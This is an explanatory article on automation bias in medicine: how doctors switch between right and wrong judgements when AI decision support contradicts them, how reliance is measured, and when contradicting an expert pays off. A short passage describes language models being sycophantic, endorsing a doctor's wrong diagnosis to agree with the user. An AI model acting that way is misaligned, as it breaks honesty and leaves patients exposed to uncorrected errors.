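# How AI disagreement with correct experts affects decisions in high-stakes professions

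## What happens when an AI system and an expert disagree

Doctors, and to a lesser degree judges, social workers and pilots, now make some of their decisions with the help of software known as decision support. A program marks a spot on a scan, warns against a prescription or proposes a diagnosis, and a human professional decides how to respond and remains responsible for the decision. When the program and the professional disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the professional must either keep the first judgement or change it. Psychologists, physicians and computer scientists study that choice because it affects the quality of the final decision, as does the program's accuracy. A program that is right more often than its users can still lead some of them to abandon correct judgements.

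An infundibulum is a small, harmless widening of an artery at the point where a branch leaves it. On a brain scan it can look like an aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall that may burst and bleed. A radiologist may be certain, correctly, that she is looking at an infundibulum, and then see that a commercial AI program has marked it as an aneurysm. If she defers to the program, the patient receives a worrying false diagnosis and another scan, or even a catheter examination of the arteries, which carries its own risks. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich read scans of this kind for *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The least experienced readers became more suspicious of healthy vessels that the program had flagged, but they also missed fewer real aneurysms with the program than without it.

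### Who was right, and who switched

An AI system contradicts an expert when it labels her judgement wrong or gives a conflicting answer. The contradiction is false if the expert was right, and true if she was wrong and the AI system's answer is right. An expert makes a harmful switch when she gives up a right judgement after a false contradiction, and a helpful switch when she replaces a wrong judgement with a right one after a true contradiction.

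An expert and an AI system can both be wrong and still disagree, but only if the question has more than two possible answers. The expert may then replace one wrong answer with another. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), radiologists chose among five intervals for a follow-up scan. Of their 12 changes of advice, 4 were from one wrong interval to another, and 3 of those 4 moved closer to the correct interval.

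Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, published a count for every combination. In their study, 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn cancerous. They judged, with and without AI assistance, whether the lining already showed cancer or its precursors.

| Expert's first judgement | AI system's answer | Expert's final judgement | Outcome | Judgements in the endoscopy trial |
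|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right judgement kept | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch | 86 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong judgement kept | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Error remains | 79 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Expert finds the answer without help | 5 |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, no change | 629 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Expert drops an answer that the AI system supported | 11 |

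The rate of harmful switches depends on the denominator. The 20 harmful switches make up 2% of all 1,034 judgements, 16% of all changes between right and wrong, 3% of the judgements that were initially right, and 29% of the cases in which a right examiner faced a wrong AI system. All four figures are correct, but only the last measures how often examiners who were right switched to a wrong answer when the AI system contradicted them. Published summaries can confuse these rates. The abstract of the endoscopy trial gives 9% as the share of initially correct diagnoses that examiners changed to incorrect ones. In the trial's tables, 9% is the share of all changes that went from right to wrong although the AI system was right. According to the counts, examiners abandoned about 4% of their correct first diagnoses (31 of 710) for any reason.

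### Automation bias

Decision support ranges from pop-up warnings in prescribing systems to programs that read X-rays. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary of new federal guidance by the law firm Cooley. Psychologists use the same vocabulary for exempt and non-exempt software. Their central term is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the idea came from aviation research and medical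 researchers took it up later.

The same definition separates commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested medical students for both errors using a simulated prescribing system. In some scenarios the system warned against a safe drug, and a student who then left the drug out made a commission error. The same scenarios contained a dangerous prescription that the system did not flag, and a student who let it through made an omission error.

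In practice, an AI system's silence can be hard to tell apart from a contradiction. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, labelled some chest X-rays "Normal" when they showed cancer. A radiologist who would have spotted the tumour sees a label that explicitly contradicts her. If the program had marked only positive findings, the same mistake would have left the image unmarked, and a missing mark is easier to overlook.

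Commission errors and harmful switches overlap but are not the same. A harmful switch requires that the person had the right answer first, whereas a student who drops a safe drug after a false warning has made a commission error whether or not he would have prescribed it without the warning. Some of the students who saw no warnings also left out the safe drugs. Not every harmful switch is a sign of automation bias, either. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider a system that performs better than its user on average and whose errors follow no pattern the user could learn to spot. The user does best to follow such a system every time, even though she will sometimes give up a right answer by doing so.

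### Measuring a change of mind

Schemmer and colleagues also proposed what have become the two standard measures of appropriate reliance, that is, of how well people tell good advice from bad. They borrowed the procedure from older research on human advisers: a person decides, receives advice, and decides again. From the two decisions and the correct answer they compute

- relative self-reliance = right judgements kept ÷ (right judgements kept + harmful switches)
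- relative AI reliance = helpful switches ÷ (helpful switches + wrong judgements kept)

Self-reliance is the share of right judgements that people keep against wrong advice, and AI reliance is the share of wrong judgements that they correct after right advice. Ideally, both equal 1 (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*). Neither measure means much alone, because an expert who never listens to the AI scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, and one who always obeys it scores the reverse. The endoscopists scored 0.71 (50 of 70) on self-reliance and 0.36 (86 of 240) on AI reliance, so they were considerably more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

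Both formulas leave out every case in which the first judgement matches the advice. If a doctor diagnoses cancer, the program gives the same result and the doctor keeps her diagnosis, nobody can tell whether she relied on the program or on her own judgement.

Older measures ignore this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a simpler scheme, which counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Under that scheme the endoscopists would have over-relied 99 times, but in 79 of those cases they had already been wrong, so the AI system had not led them away from a correct answer. Some of the reviewed studies also report how often people agree with the system or switch their answers, but these rates don't measure whether agreeing or switching was a good idea.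 The findings may also not apply to experts, because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, who seldom have a trained judgement to give up.

Whichever formula they use, researchers can detect a switch only if they recorded the expert's judgement before the AI gave its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) requires the same record to compare how well the human and AI performed together with how well an ideal combination of their separate judgements would have performed. Laboratory studies of reliance usually record this initial judgement, but many clinical studies do not.

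In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw diagnostic suggestions during the consultation, and in 29 of the 51 consultations where the suggestion was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis. The program also produced suggestions for physicians who worked unaided but didn't show them, and those physicians still gave its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations. People and programs find the same cases hard and are misled by the same details, so a matching error is weak evidence that the program influenced the physician.

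Other studies compare average accuracy with and without AI. In the largest of the three designs that *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) pools, 159 radiologists each read some cases with AI assistance and different cases without it. This shows whether a radiologist's accuracy rose or fell overall, but not how often the AI led a radiologist to abandon a correct answer. If a radiologist switched from right to wrong on ten cases and from wrong to right on ten others, the average would be the same as if they had never switched.

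A common compromise is to have the same experts read the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with the AI system and once without. Kim and colleagues did this, with a gap of at least four weeks. The example of the radiologist at the start of this section is therefore slightly simplified. On the assisted reading, the Munich radiologists looked at the program's marks first, and the researchers inferred changes of mind by comparing the two readings. Experts' judgements vary somewhat from month to month even without AI, so some of the changes that look like the AI system's influence are ordinary inconsistency. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a study of ear disease, the readings were three months apart. Of the 46 changes from a right to a wrong diagnosis, 33 were on images that the AI system had diagnosed correctly, so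 those 33 were not caused by the AI system wrongly contradicting the clinician.

There are ways to allow for this wavering. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts every loss of accuracy after AI assistance, and separately counts the losses in which the pathologist adopted the program's wrong answer. Cases of agreement can also serve as a baseline. The endoscopists abandoned a correct judgement in 11 of 640 cases when the AI system agreed with them and in 20 of 70 when it disagreed, a gap too wide for wavering alone to explain.

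Ewals and colleagues recorded each expert's first judgement in the same sitting as the advice, which avoids a long gap but leaves some ambiguity. The experts see the case again when they get the advice, and a second look alone can change their minds. People who have just committed themselves to an answer may also defend it harder than they otherwise would, in which case this design understates how easily advice changes their minds in ordinary work.

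### How anyone knows who was right

All these counts depend on knowing the correct answer. Tissue samples usually provide the most reliable one. Roser and colleagues had a pathologist's finding for every video, and Bernstein and colleagues used only cancers confirmed by biopsy. But surgeons do not take tissue from lungs that look healthy, so for the normal X-rays Bernstein and colleagues relied on CT scans that showed no nodule and were taken within two weeks of the X-ray.

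When there is no tissue sample to show whether the AI system or the expert was right, researchers can look at what later happens to the patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows disagreements over pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, to the patient's next scan. Where radiologists had rejected a positive finding by the AI system, radiologist and system agreed on a clot in 31% of the later scans and on no clot in 65%. These later scans are imperfect evidence of who was right about the first scan, because clots can form or dissolve in between. The patients whom doctors chose to scan again are also not a random sample.

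Ewals and colleagues picked scans old enough that they knew which patients had developed lung cancer. But knowing who developed cancer does not establish whether "scan again in three months" was the right advice given what the image showed at the time, so they had two expert radiologists apply a published guideline to judge this.

Many studies use expert panels like these to define the correct answer. They are the weakest of the usual standards because they measure one set of experts against another. In the aneurysm study, two senior neuroradiologists agreed on all twenty cases, but catheter angiography, the definitive test, was available for only one. Yi and colleagues kept only the ear images on which two specialists agreed and did not record how many they discarded. The discarded images were presumably the ambiguous ones, where a clinician and an AI system would be most likely to differ.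 The same two specialists also labelled the images used to train the AI system. The system then matched their labels on 95% of the test images, while three professors of otology working unaided matched them on 79%. Part of this gap may reflect how well the system had learned the way these two specialists label images.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* expresses its expert reference as a probability between 0 and 1, which shows the uncertainty more openly. But counting switches still requires a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a reference of 0.55, a radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 0.45 counts as wrong.

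Errors in the reference matter more here than in an ordinary test of accuracy. Suppose an expert and an AI system disagree on 100 of 1,000 scans, and the reference is wrong on 20 of the 1,000, an error rate of 2%. Reference panels tend to make mistakes on the same scans that experts and AI systems disagree about. If all 20 errors fall among the 100 disagreements, a fifth of the judgments about who was right are wrong. Some switches counted as harmful were then helpful, and vice versa.

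### Models that agree too readily

For most of their history, decision-support programs could not take the doctor's opinion into account when they marked an image or issued a warning. Large language models, which answer questions in conversation, often receive that opinion along with the question. They also tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, a weakness called sycophancy that older systems lacked. When a doctor brings a wrong diagnosis to a sycophantic model, the model approves it, and the doctor loses a chance to correct it. Developers therefore train their models to agree less readily, but this training can go too far and make a model reject true statements as well.

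Unlike a mark on a scan, a language model's output can also include arguments for its answer. Sánchez raises the concern, not yet directly tested, that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the output deserves. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. An AI system that contradicts experts more readily will produce more correct contradictions and more incorrect ones, and how many of each depends first on how often the expert was wrong.

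## When it pays for an AI system to contradict an expert

Take a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. If the expert and the AI system disagree about it, exactly one of them is right. Let h be the expert's accuracy, meaning the share of such questions that she answers correctly on her own, and let a be the system's. Suppose for the moment that their errors are independent, so that the system does no worse on the cases she gets wrong than on the others. She is then right and the system wrong in a share h(1 − a) of all cases, and the system is right and she is wrong in a share a(1 − h). When they disagree, the chance that the expert is right is therefore

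h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

When an expert and an AI system disagree on a yes/no question, the more accurate of the two is always more likely to be right. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the system 85%, they disagree in 22% of cases. The expert is right in 61% of those, so the system is usually wrong when it contradicts her. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, she is right in only 31% of disagreements.

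The formula should use the expert's and the system's accuracy on cases like the one being decided. A radiologist who reads 90% of all scans correctly may do much worse when the disease is rare or the image is blurred, and the formula should then use the lower figure.

### Shared errors and questions with many answers

Experts and AI systems often fail on the same cases, which makes disagreements rarer. If h and a stay fixed, this overlap removes as many disagreements in which the expert is right as disagreements in which the system is right. The smaller group loses a larger fraction of its cases, so the more accurate party is right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

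In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared paid online raters with language models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and one of the models was right on 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% and the model alone on 15.5%, compared with about 22% and 24% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41. These raters were not professionals, but if the errors of an expert and an AI system were equally correlated, the 90%-accurate expert would be right in 69% of her disagreements with the 85%-accurate system, compared with 61% if their errors were independent. The 80%-accurate expert would be right in only 19% of her disagreements with the 90%-accurate system, compared with 31%.

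An AI system can also lead experts to make the same errors it does. Raters who saw a model's suggestions before answering were right on 21% of the questions that the model got wrong, while unassisted raters were right on 37%. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that experts who see the system's answer before forming their own judgement will catch fewer of its errors.

People tend to overlook how much of an AI system's advice rests on information they have already used. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a decision-maker who treats all of that advice as fresh evidence. If a doctor and the system have both weighed the same blood test, for example, the doctor counts it twice. In their model, this does little harm when the human and the system share little information. With a moderate overlap, a weak system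 makes the human's decisions worse, and it is better to withhold its advice even though it contains some new information. With a large overlap, it is always best for the human to decide alone or, if the system is good enough, for the system to do so. The most favourable case is the opposite one, in which the system tends to be right where the human is wrong. A decision-maker can then find strategies that guarantee an improvement, as Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*.

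If a question has more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong and still disagree. This adds a third term to the denominator of the formula, (1 − h)(1 − a)d, where d is the chance that two wrong answers differ. Suppose an expert gets a set of hard diagnoses right half the time and the system gets them right 60% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the expert is right in 29% of cases, the system in 43%, and neither in the remaining 29%. The system is therefore more likely to be wrong than right in these disagreements, even though it is more accurate than the expert. It would do better to object without offering a diagnosis, because the expert is wrong in 71% of them.

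### The break-even confidence

Suppose the system has reached an answer that conflicts with the expert's, and puts the chance that it is right and she is wrong at q. Whether it should contradict her depends on five other quantities:

- r, the helpful switch rate: the share of true contradictions that lead to a helpful switch
- w, the harmful switch rate: the share of false contradictions that lead to a harmful switch
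- B, the benefit of a helpful switch
- C, the harm of a harmful switch
- t, the cost of attention: the time and distraction that every contradiction costs, whether or not the expert changes her mind

With probability q the contradiction is true, and the expected benefit is qrB. With probability 1 − q it is false, and the expected harm is (1 − q)wC. The expert pays t either way. Contradicting her is worthwhile on average if

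qrB > (1 − q)wC + t

Collecting the terms that contain q gives q(rB + wC) > t + wC, so the system should contradict only if q is greater than

q* = (t + wC) / (rB + wC)

If the two switch rates are equal, the two stakes are equal and an objection takes up no attention, the system should object whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold q* is one half. Otherwise, q* is one half only when rB happens to equal wC + 2t.

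The endoscopists in the previous section made harmful switches in 28.6% of the cases where they could have, and helpful ones in 35.8%. If the stakes are equal and considering a contradiction takes no attention, those rates put q* at 44%. The system could then be wrong slightly more often than right without doing net harm, because the endoscopists followed its correct contradictions somewhat more often than its false ones. If the attention each contradiction took were worth only 5% of the benefit of a helpful switch, the threshold would rise to 52%.

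The stakes matter far more. Suppose that missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, and that the switch rates are the same in both directions. If the endoscopist judges the tissue healthy and the system flags cancer, the system should object when q is above 7%. If she judges it cancerous and the system classifies it as healthy, the system should object only when q is above 89%. A single threshold for every contradiction would therefore be badly wrong in at least one of these cases. If a matter is so trivial that t exceeds rB, then q* is greater than 1, and the system should not contradict the expert even when q is 100%.

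The calculation assumes that q is calibrated, so that the system is right in about 70% of the cases where q is 70%. It also assumes a yes/no question. With more than two possible answers, some contradictions that look harmless lead the expert from one wrong answer to another. The resulting harm may be much smaller than C, or occasionally larger if the new error is more dangerous.

A similar rule appears in *The Value of AI Advice* by Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), who designed an adviser that contradicts only if this lowers the expected loss, counting the effort of reconciling the two opinions. Their rule uses one acceptance rate, p, for good and bad advice alike. Setting both r and w to p turns the threshold into

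q* = (C + t/p) / (B + C)

When experts accept fewer of an AI system's contradictions, the expected benefit and harm of each one shrink, but the interruption takes just as much attention, so the system must be surer before it speaks. Suppose accepting a correct contradiction does as much good as accepting a wrong one does harm, and the interruption itself does 5% as much harm. The system must then be at least 55% sure it is right if experts accept half its contradictions, and 75% sure if they accept a tenth. In simulations, advisers that were selective in this way added more value than advisers trained only for accuracy, which sometimes left the expert and adviser together doing worse than the expert alone. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found in a large experiment that people decided better when an algorithm advised them only where it expected to help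 than when it always advised them.

Keeping r and w separate matters because much of the value of advice depends on the difference between them. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), an analysis from the late 1980s, describes a hypothetical user who is right on 60% of problems and an aid that is right on 70%. The user accepts half of the advice, without being able to tell good from bad, and the time she spends considering it cuts her own accuracy to 40% when she rejects it. Together they are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If she instead accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they are right 66% of the time, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the 70% she would get by always following the aid.

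### When the expert is seldom wrong

Experts in high-stakes professions get most of their routine decisions right, so a system that checks them has far more chances to object wrongly than correctly. Suppose an expert errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the system objects to 90% of her errors and to 10% of her right decisions. It makes 45 correct objections and 95 wrong ones. About two thirds of its objections are therefore wrong, even though it judges 90% of her decisions correctly. If she were equally likely to accept a correct objection or a wrong one, she would make about two harmful changes for every helpful one.

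Doctors face the same arithmetic in screening and often get it wrong. In the mammography example that von Felten and colleagues cite, a test detects 80% of breast cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that probability have often given the detection rate instead. An expert who hears that a system catches 90% of errors could make the same mistake by assuming each objection is 90% likely to be right.

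The designer can make the system object less often, but it will then miss more errors. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off, and Meyer and Kuchar (2020) apply it to alarms in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. A detector reduces its evidence to one number and sounds an alarm if the number passes a cutoff. The number tends to be higher when there is a real problem, but the ranges with and without a problem overlap, so some false alarms and misses are unavoidable. The distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures how well the detector can tell problems from non-problems. Moving the cutoff changes the mix of false alarms and misses but not d′.

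The best cutoff depends on how common problems are and what the errors cost. If P is the share of cases with a real problem, the alarm should sound once the evidence is β* times as likely to arise from a problem as from its absence, where

β* = [(1 − P) / P] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here the "problem" is an error by the expert, so P is 0.05 and the first factor is 19. If a needless objection and a missed error do equal harm, the system should object only when its evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the expert is wrong as if she is right. The table applies this rule to the example above. It keeps the system's d′ at 2.56, the value implied by the 90% and 10% rates, and assumes bell-shaped distributions and equal switch rates. It also ignores the attention that objections take up.

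| Benefit of a helpful switch, relative to the harm of a harmful one | Errors objected to | Right decisions objected to | True contradictions | False contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times as large | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 |
| 10 times as large | 85% | 6.3% | 42 | 60 |
| Equal | 55% | 0.8% | 28 | 7 |

The original setting is best only if correcting an error does 19 times as much good as a harmful switch does harm. That may be true for a missed cancer, but hardly for a minor choice between two drugs. If the benefit and harm are equal, the same system should leave almost half of the expert's errors unchallenged, and four out of five of its objections would then be right.

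### What false alarms do to later ones

The break-even formula treats each contradiction in isolation, but an expert who works with a system every day remembers its earlier contradictions. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that no action is needed. A doctor complies with an AI system if she acts on its objection, and relies on it if she skips a check because it raised no objection. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance to omission errors.

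In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed problems should reduce reliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether these effects stay separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. Some worked unaided, some had a perfect alarm, and two groups had an alarm that was right on 60% of trials. The alarm's errors were all false alarms for one of these two groups and all misses for the other.

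The students with false alarms were clearly worse at detecting failures than those with no alarm (d′ of 2.04 against 3.03). Those whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, not reliably different from working unaided. False alarms also hurt performance on the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, presumably because the students no longer trusted the silence and kept looking at the gauge. So false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The students still responded to 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. But they could check each alarm against the gauge, and failures occurred on half the trials, far more often than most experts make mistakes.

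Even correct advice can make people less willing to accept later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, each with several options of which two were equally good. The AI adviser gave one group no advice on two of the early decisions. On those same decisions, it recommended one of the good options to the other group regardless of what each participant had chosen, so it sometimes contradicted people who had already chosen well. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions. Participants who rated their own financial skills highest changed their minds after 53% of recommendations if the adviser had earlier stayed silent, and after 38% if it had not. The remaining participants accepted slightly less advice after silence (68% against 73%), but this difference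 could be due to chance.

The adviser was never wrong in this experiment, so the self-rated experts weren't reacting to bad advice. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. But the first group had also read that the adviser would speak only when its input was likely to help, and that description alone may have made its advice more persuasive. On either account, a needless contradiction makes the expert less receptive to the next one. Designers who apply the break-even formula to a system in daily use should include that later loss in t, which raises the threshold.

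### Is there a minimum accuracy?

In signal detection theory, even a weak aid can improve a person's decisions. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best that a person and an alarm can achieve together if their information is independent. If each has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, together they reach about 1.3. If the alarm's d′ is only 0.5 and the person's is still 1, they reach 1.08, so the alarm adds almost nothing even when the user gives it exactly the right weight. A user who trusts this weaker alarm too little loses almost nothing, but one who trusts it too much does worse than she would alone. An expert is therefore unlikely to benefit from a weak aid in practice.

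The best-known practical minimum comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who proposed that an aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than no aid. Reliability means the share of all cases, with and without a problem, in which the aid is right. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. They then fitted a straight line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

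Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter inclusion rules and used effect sizes instead of scores. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.65, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. More seriously, only 2 of their 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Most participants in the 12 studies were students. In the one study of certified air traffic controllers, a 67% reliable aid made almost no difference and a 75% reliable aid helped moderately.

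Reliability is also the wrong measure for a system that contradicts experts, because it counts every case in which the system rightly stays silent. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the system is right 900 times, a reliability of 90%, although two thirds of its objections are false. A system that never objected would score 95%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem when they evaluated software that warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The software passed the 65% mark if they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none. They also looked at the share of alarms that were true, which is closer to what an expert needs to know about a contradiction, but found no reliable link between that share and how much an aid helped.

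## Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice

The break-even formula depends on w, the share of false contradictions that make an expert give up a right answer. A real AI system makes mistakes unpredictably, often on cases that are hard for everyone, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a mistake from the difficulty of the case. Many researchers therefore write the advice themselves, make some of it wrong on purpose, and present it all to clinicians as AI output. If clinicians also judge the same cases without the planted errors, any systematic difference in their answers comes from the wrong advice. Several well-known experiments lack part of that comparison, which affects how their figures should be interpreted.

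### Mammograms and chest X-rays

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all 10 mammograms in a training set, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

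Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category for a mammogram about 80% of the time when the AI suggested it, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested a wrong category, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, and the other two groups had eleven each.

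These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. The gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. If they would have been right 60% of the time on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. For the same reason, we can't tell how many radiologists had the right category in mind and then gave it up. But the inexperienced radiologists did worse than the supposed AI system. Their rates work out to about 62% of the 40 test mammograms read correctly, and they would have got 70% right by copying every suggestion.

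Bernstein and colleagues did measure how radiologists performed without advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, each X-ray carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", and an experimenter also read the label aloud. The researchers deliberately mislabelled 12 X-rays, marking 4 that showed cancer as normal and 8 from healthy patients as abnormal.

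The three sessions with labels differed in whether the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file or that the researchers would delete it. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area on X-rays labelled abnormal. The table gives the error rates on the 12 X-rays with planted errors.

| Session | Cancers missed (labelled "Normal") | Healthy patients sent for a CT scan (labelled "Abnormal") |
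|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists did better than they had alone when the X-rays had correct labels and worse in every session when the labels were wrong, although the rise in unnecessary scans in the session with boxes narrowly missed statistical significance. They sent slightly more healthy patients for a scan when they thought the AI result would stay on file, perhaps because a recorded disagreement could be awkward later. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of its lower rate of missed cancers. The sample was also small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, and the remaining five each read only four mislabelled cancers per session, for a total of 20 readings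 per session.

The unaided session allows a rough estimate of how many right judgements the wrong labels destroyed:

net loss = (share right without advice − share right after wrong advice) ÷ share right without advice

The radiologists recognised 97.3% of the four cancers alone and 67.0% when the label was wrong and would stay on file, a net loss of 31%. For the healthy patients, the net loss was 71%. The true rate of harmful switches may be somewhat higher, because changes from wrong to right offset some of them. The loss was probably larger for the healthy patients because the radiologists were less sure about them. On their own, they almost never missed the four cancers, but they wanted to scan about half of the eight healthy patients.

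### Prescriptions

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues lets readers compare false warnings and missing warnings directly. Each of the 120 medical students worked through nine scenarios, with one dangerous prescription per scenario. Three scenarios had no decision support, three had correct support, and three had the incorrect support described earlier, which missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one.

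The students made 320 errors without support, 132 with correct support (58.8% fewer) and 597 with incorrect support (86.6% more). These totals include slips unrelated to the warnings, mostly in copying out the prescriptions. Excluding those slips, incorrect support almost tripled the errors, from 183 to 506. The students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions on their own, 8% with a correct warning and 78% when the system flagged a different drug. They left out the safe drug 7% of the time on their own and 64% of the time after a false warning.

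The students could have caught the system's mistakes. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and had told them to check every alert against a standard drug reference on screen and to believe the reference if the two conflicted. Some students looked the drug up and overrode the false warning because the reference listed no such interaction. Others overrode correct warnings, often reasoning that the patient already took the drug or needed it for a particular condition. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complex scenarios changed the rate of automation bias.

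The next table applies the net-loss formula to both experiments. For the X-rays, it uses the session in which the results stayed on file without a box.

| Experiment | Planted error | Right without advice | Right with the planted error | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, 5 radiologists | Cancer labelled "Normal" | 97% | 67% | 31% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 5 radiologists | Healthy patient labelled "Abnormal" | 49% | 14% | 71% |
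| Lyell and colleagues, 120 students | Warning against a safe drug | 93% | 36% | 61% |
| Lyell and colleagues, 120 students | No warning about a dangerous drug | 51% | 22% | 56% |

For the students, a missing warning was almost as harmful as a false one. More than half of those who would have caught the dangerous drug on their own let it through when the system didn't flag it. If designers make a system give fewer warnings to avoid false contradictions, users may read the absence of a warning as approval.

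Medical students have little experience to weigh against a confident warning. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) instead tested 26 British general practitioners, recording each doctor's first answer before showing the advice. Each doctor prescribed for 20 simulated patients, making 520 decisions in total, and the advice was wrong in 30% of cases. After seeing the advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They corrected a wrong prescription in 13.1% of all decisions and changed a correct one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

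The second figure is a share of all decisions, but wrong advice appeared in only about 156 of them. Goddard assigned it at random, so the doctors' first answers should have been right in about half of those cases, or 79. If all 27 switches from right to wrong followed wrong advice, the doctors abandoned 34% of the right answers that the system contradicted. By the same reasoning, they made about 38% of the possible helpful switches. The endoscopists who worked with a real AI system had similar rates, 29% and 36%. Even though the advice was wrong nearly a third of the time, the general practitioners got more answers right with it, because so many of their first answers were wrong.

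### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

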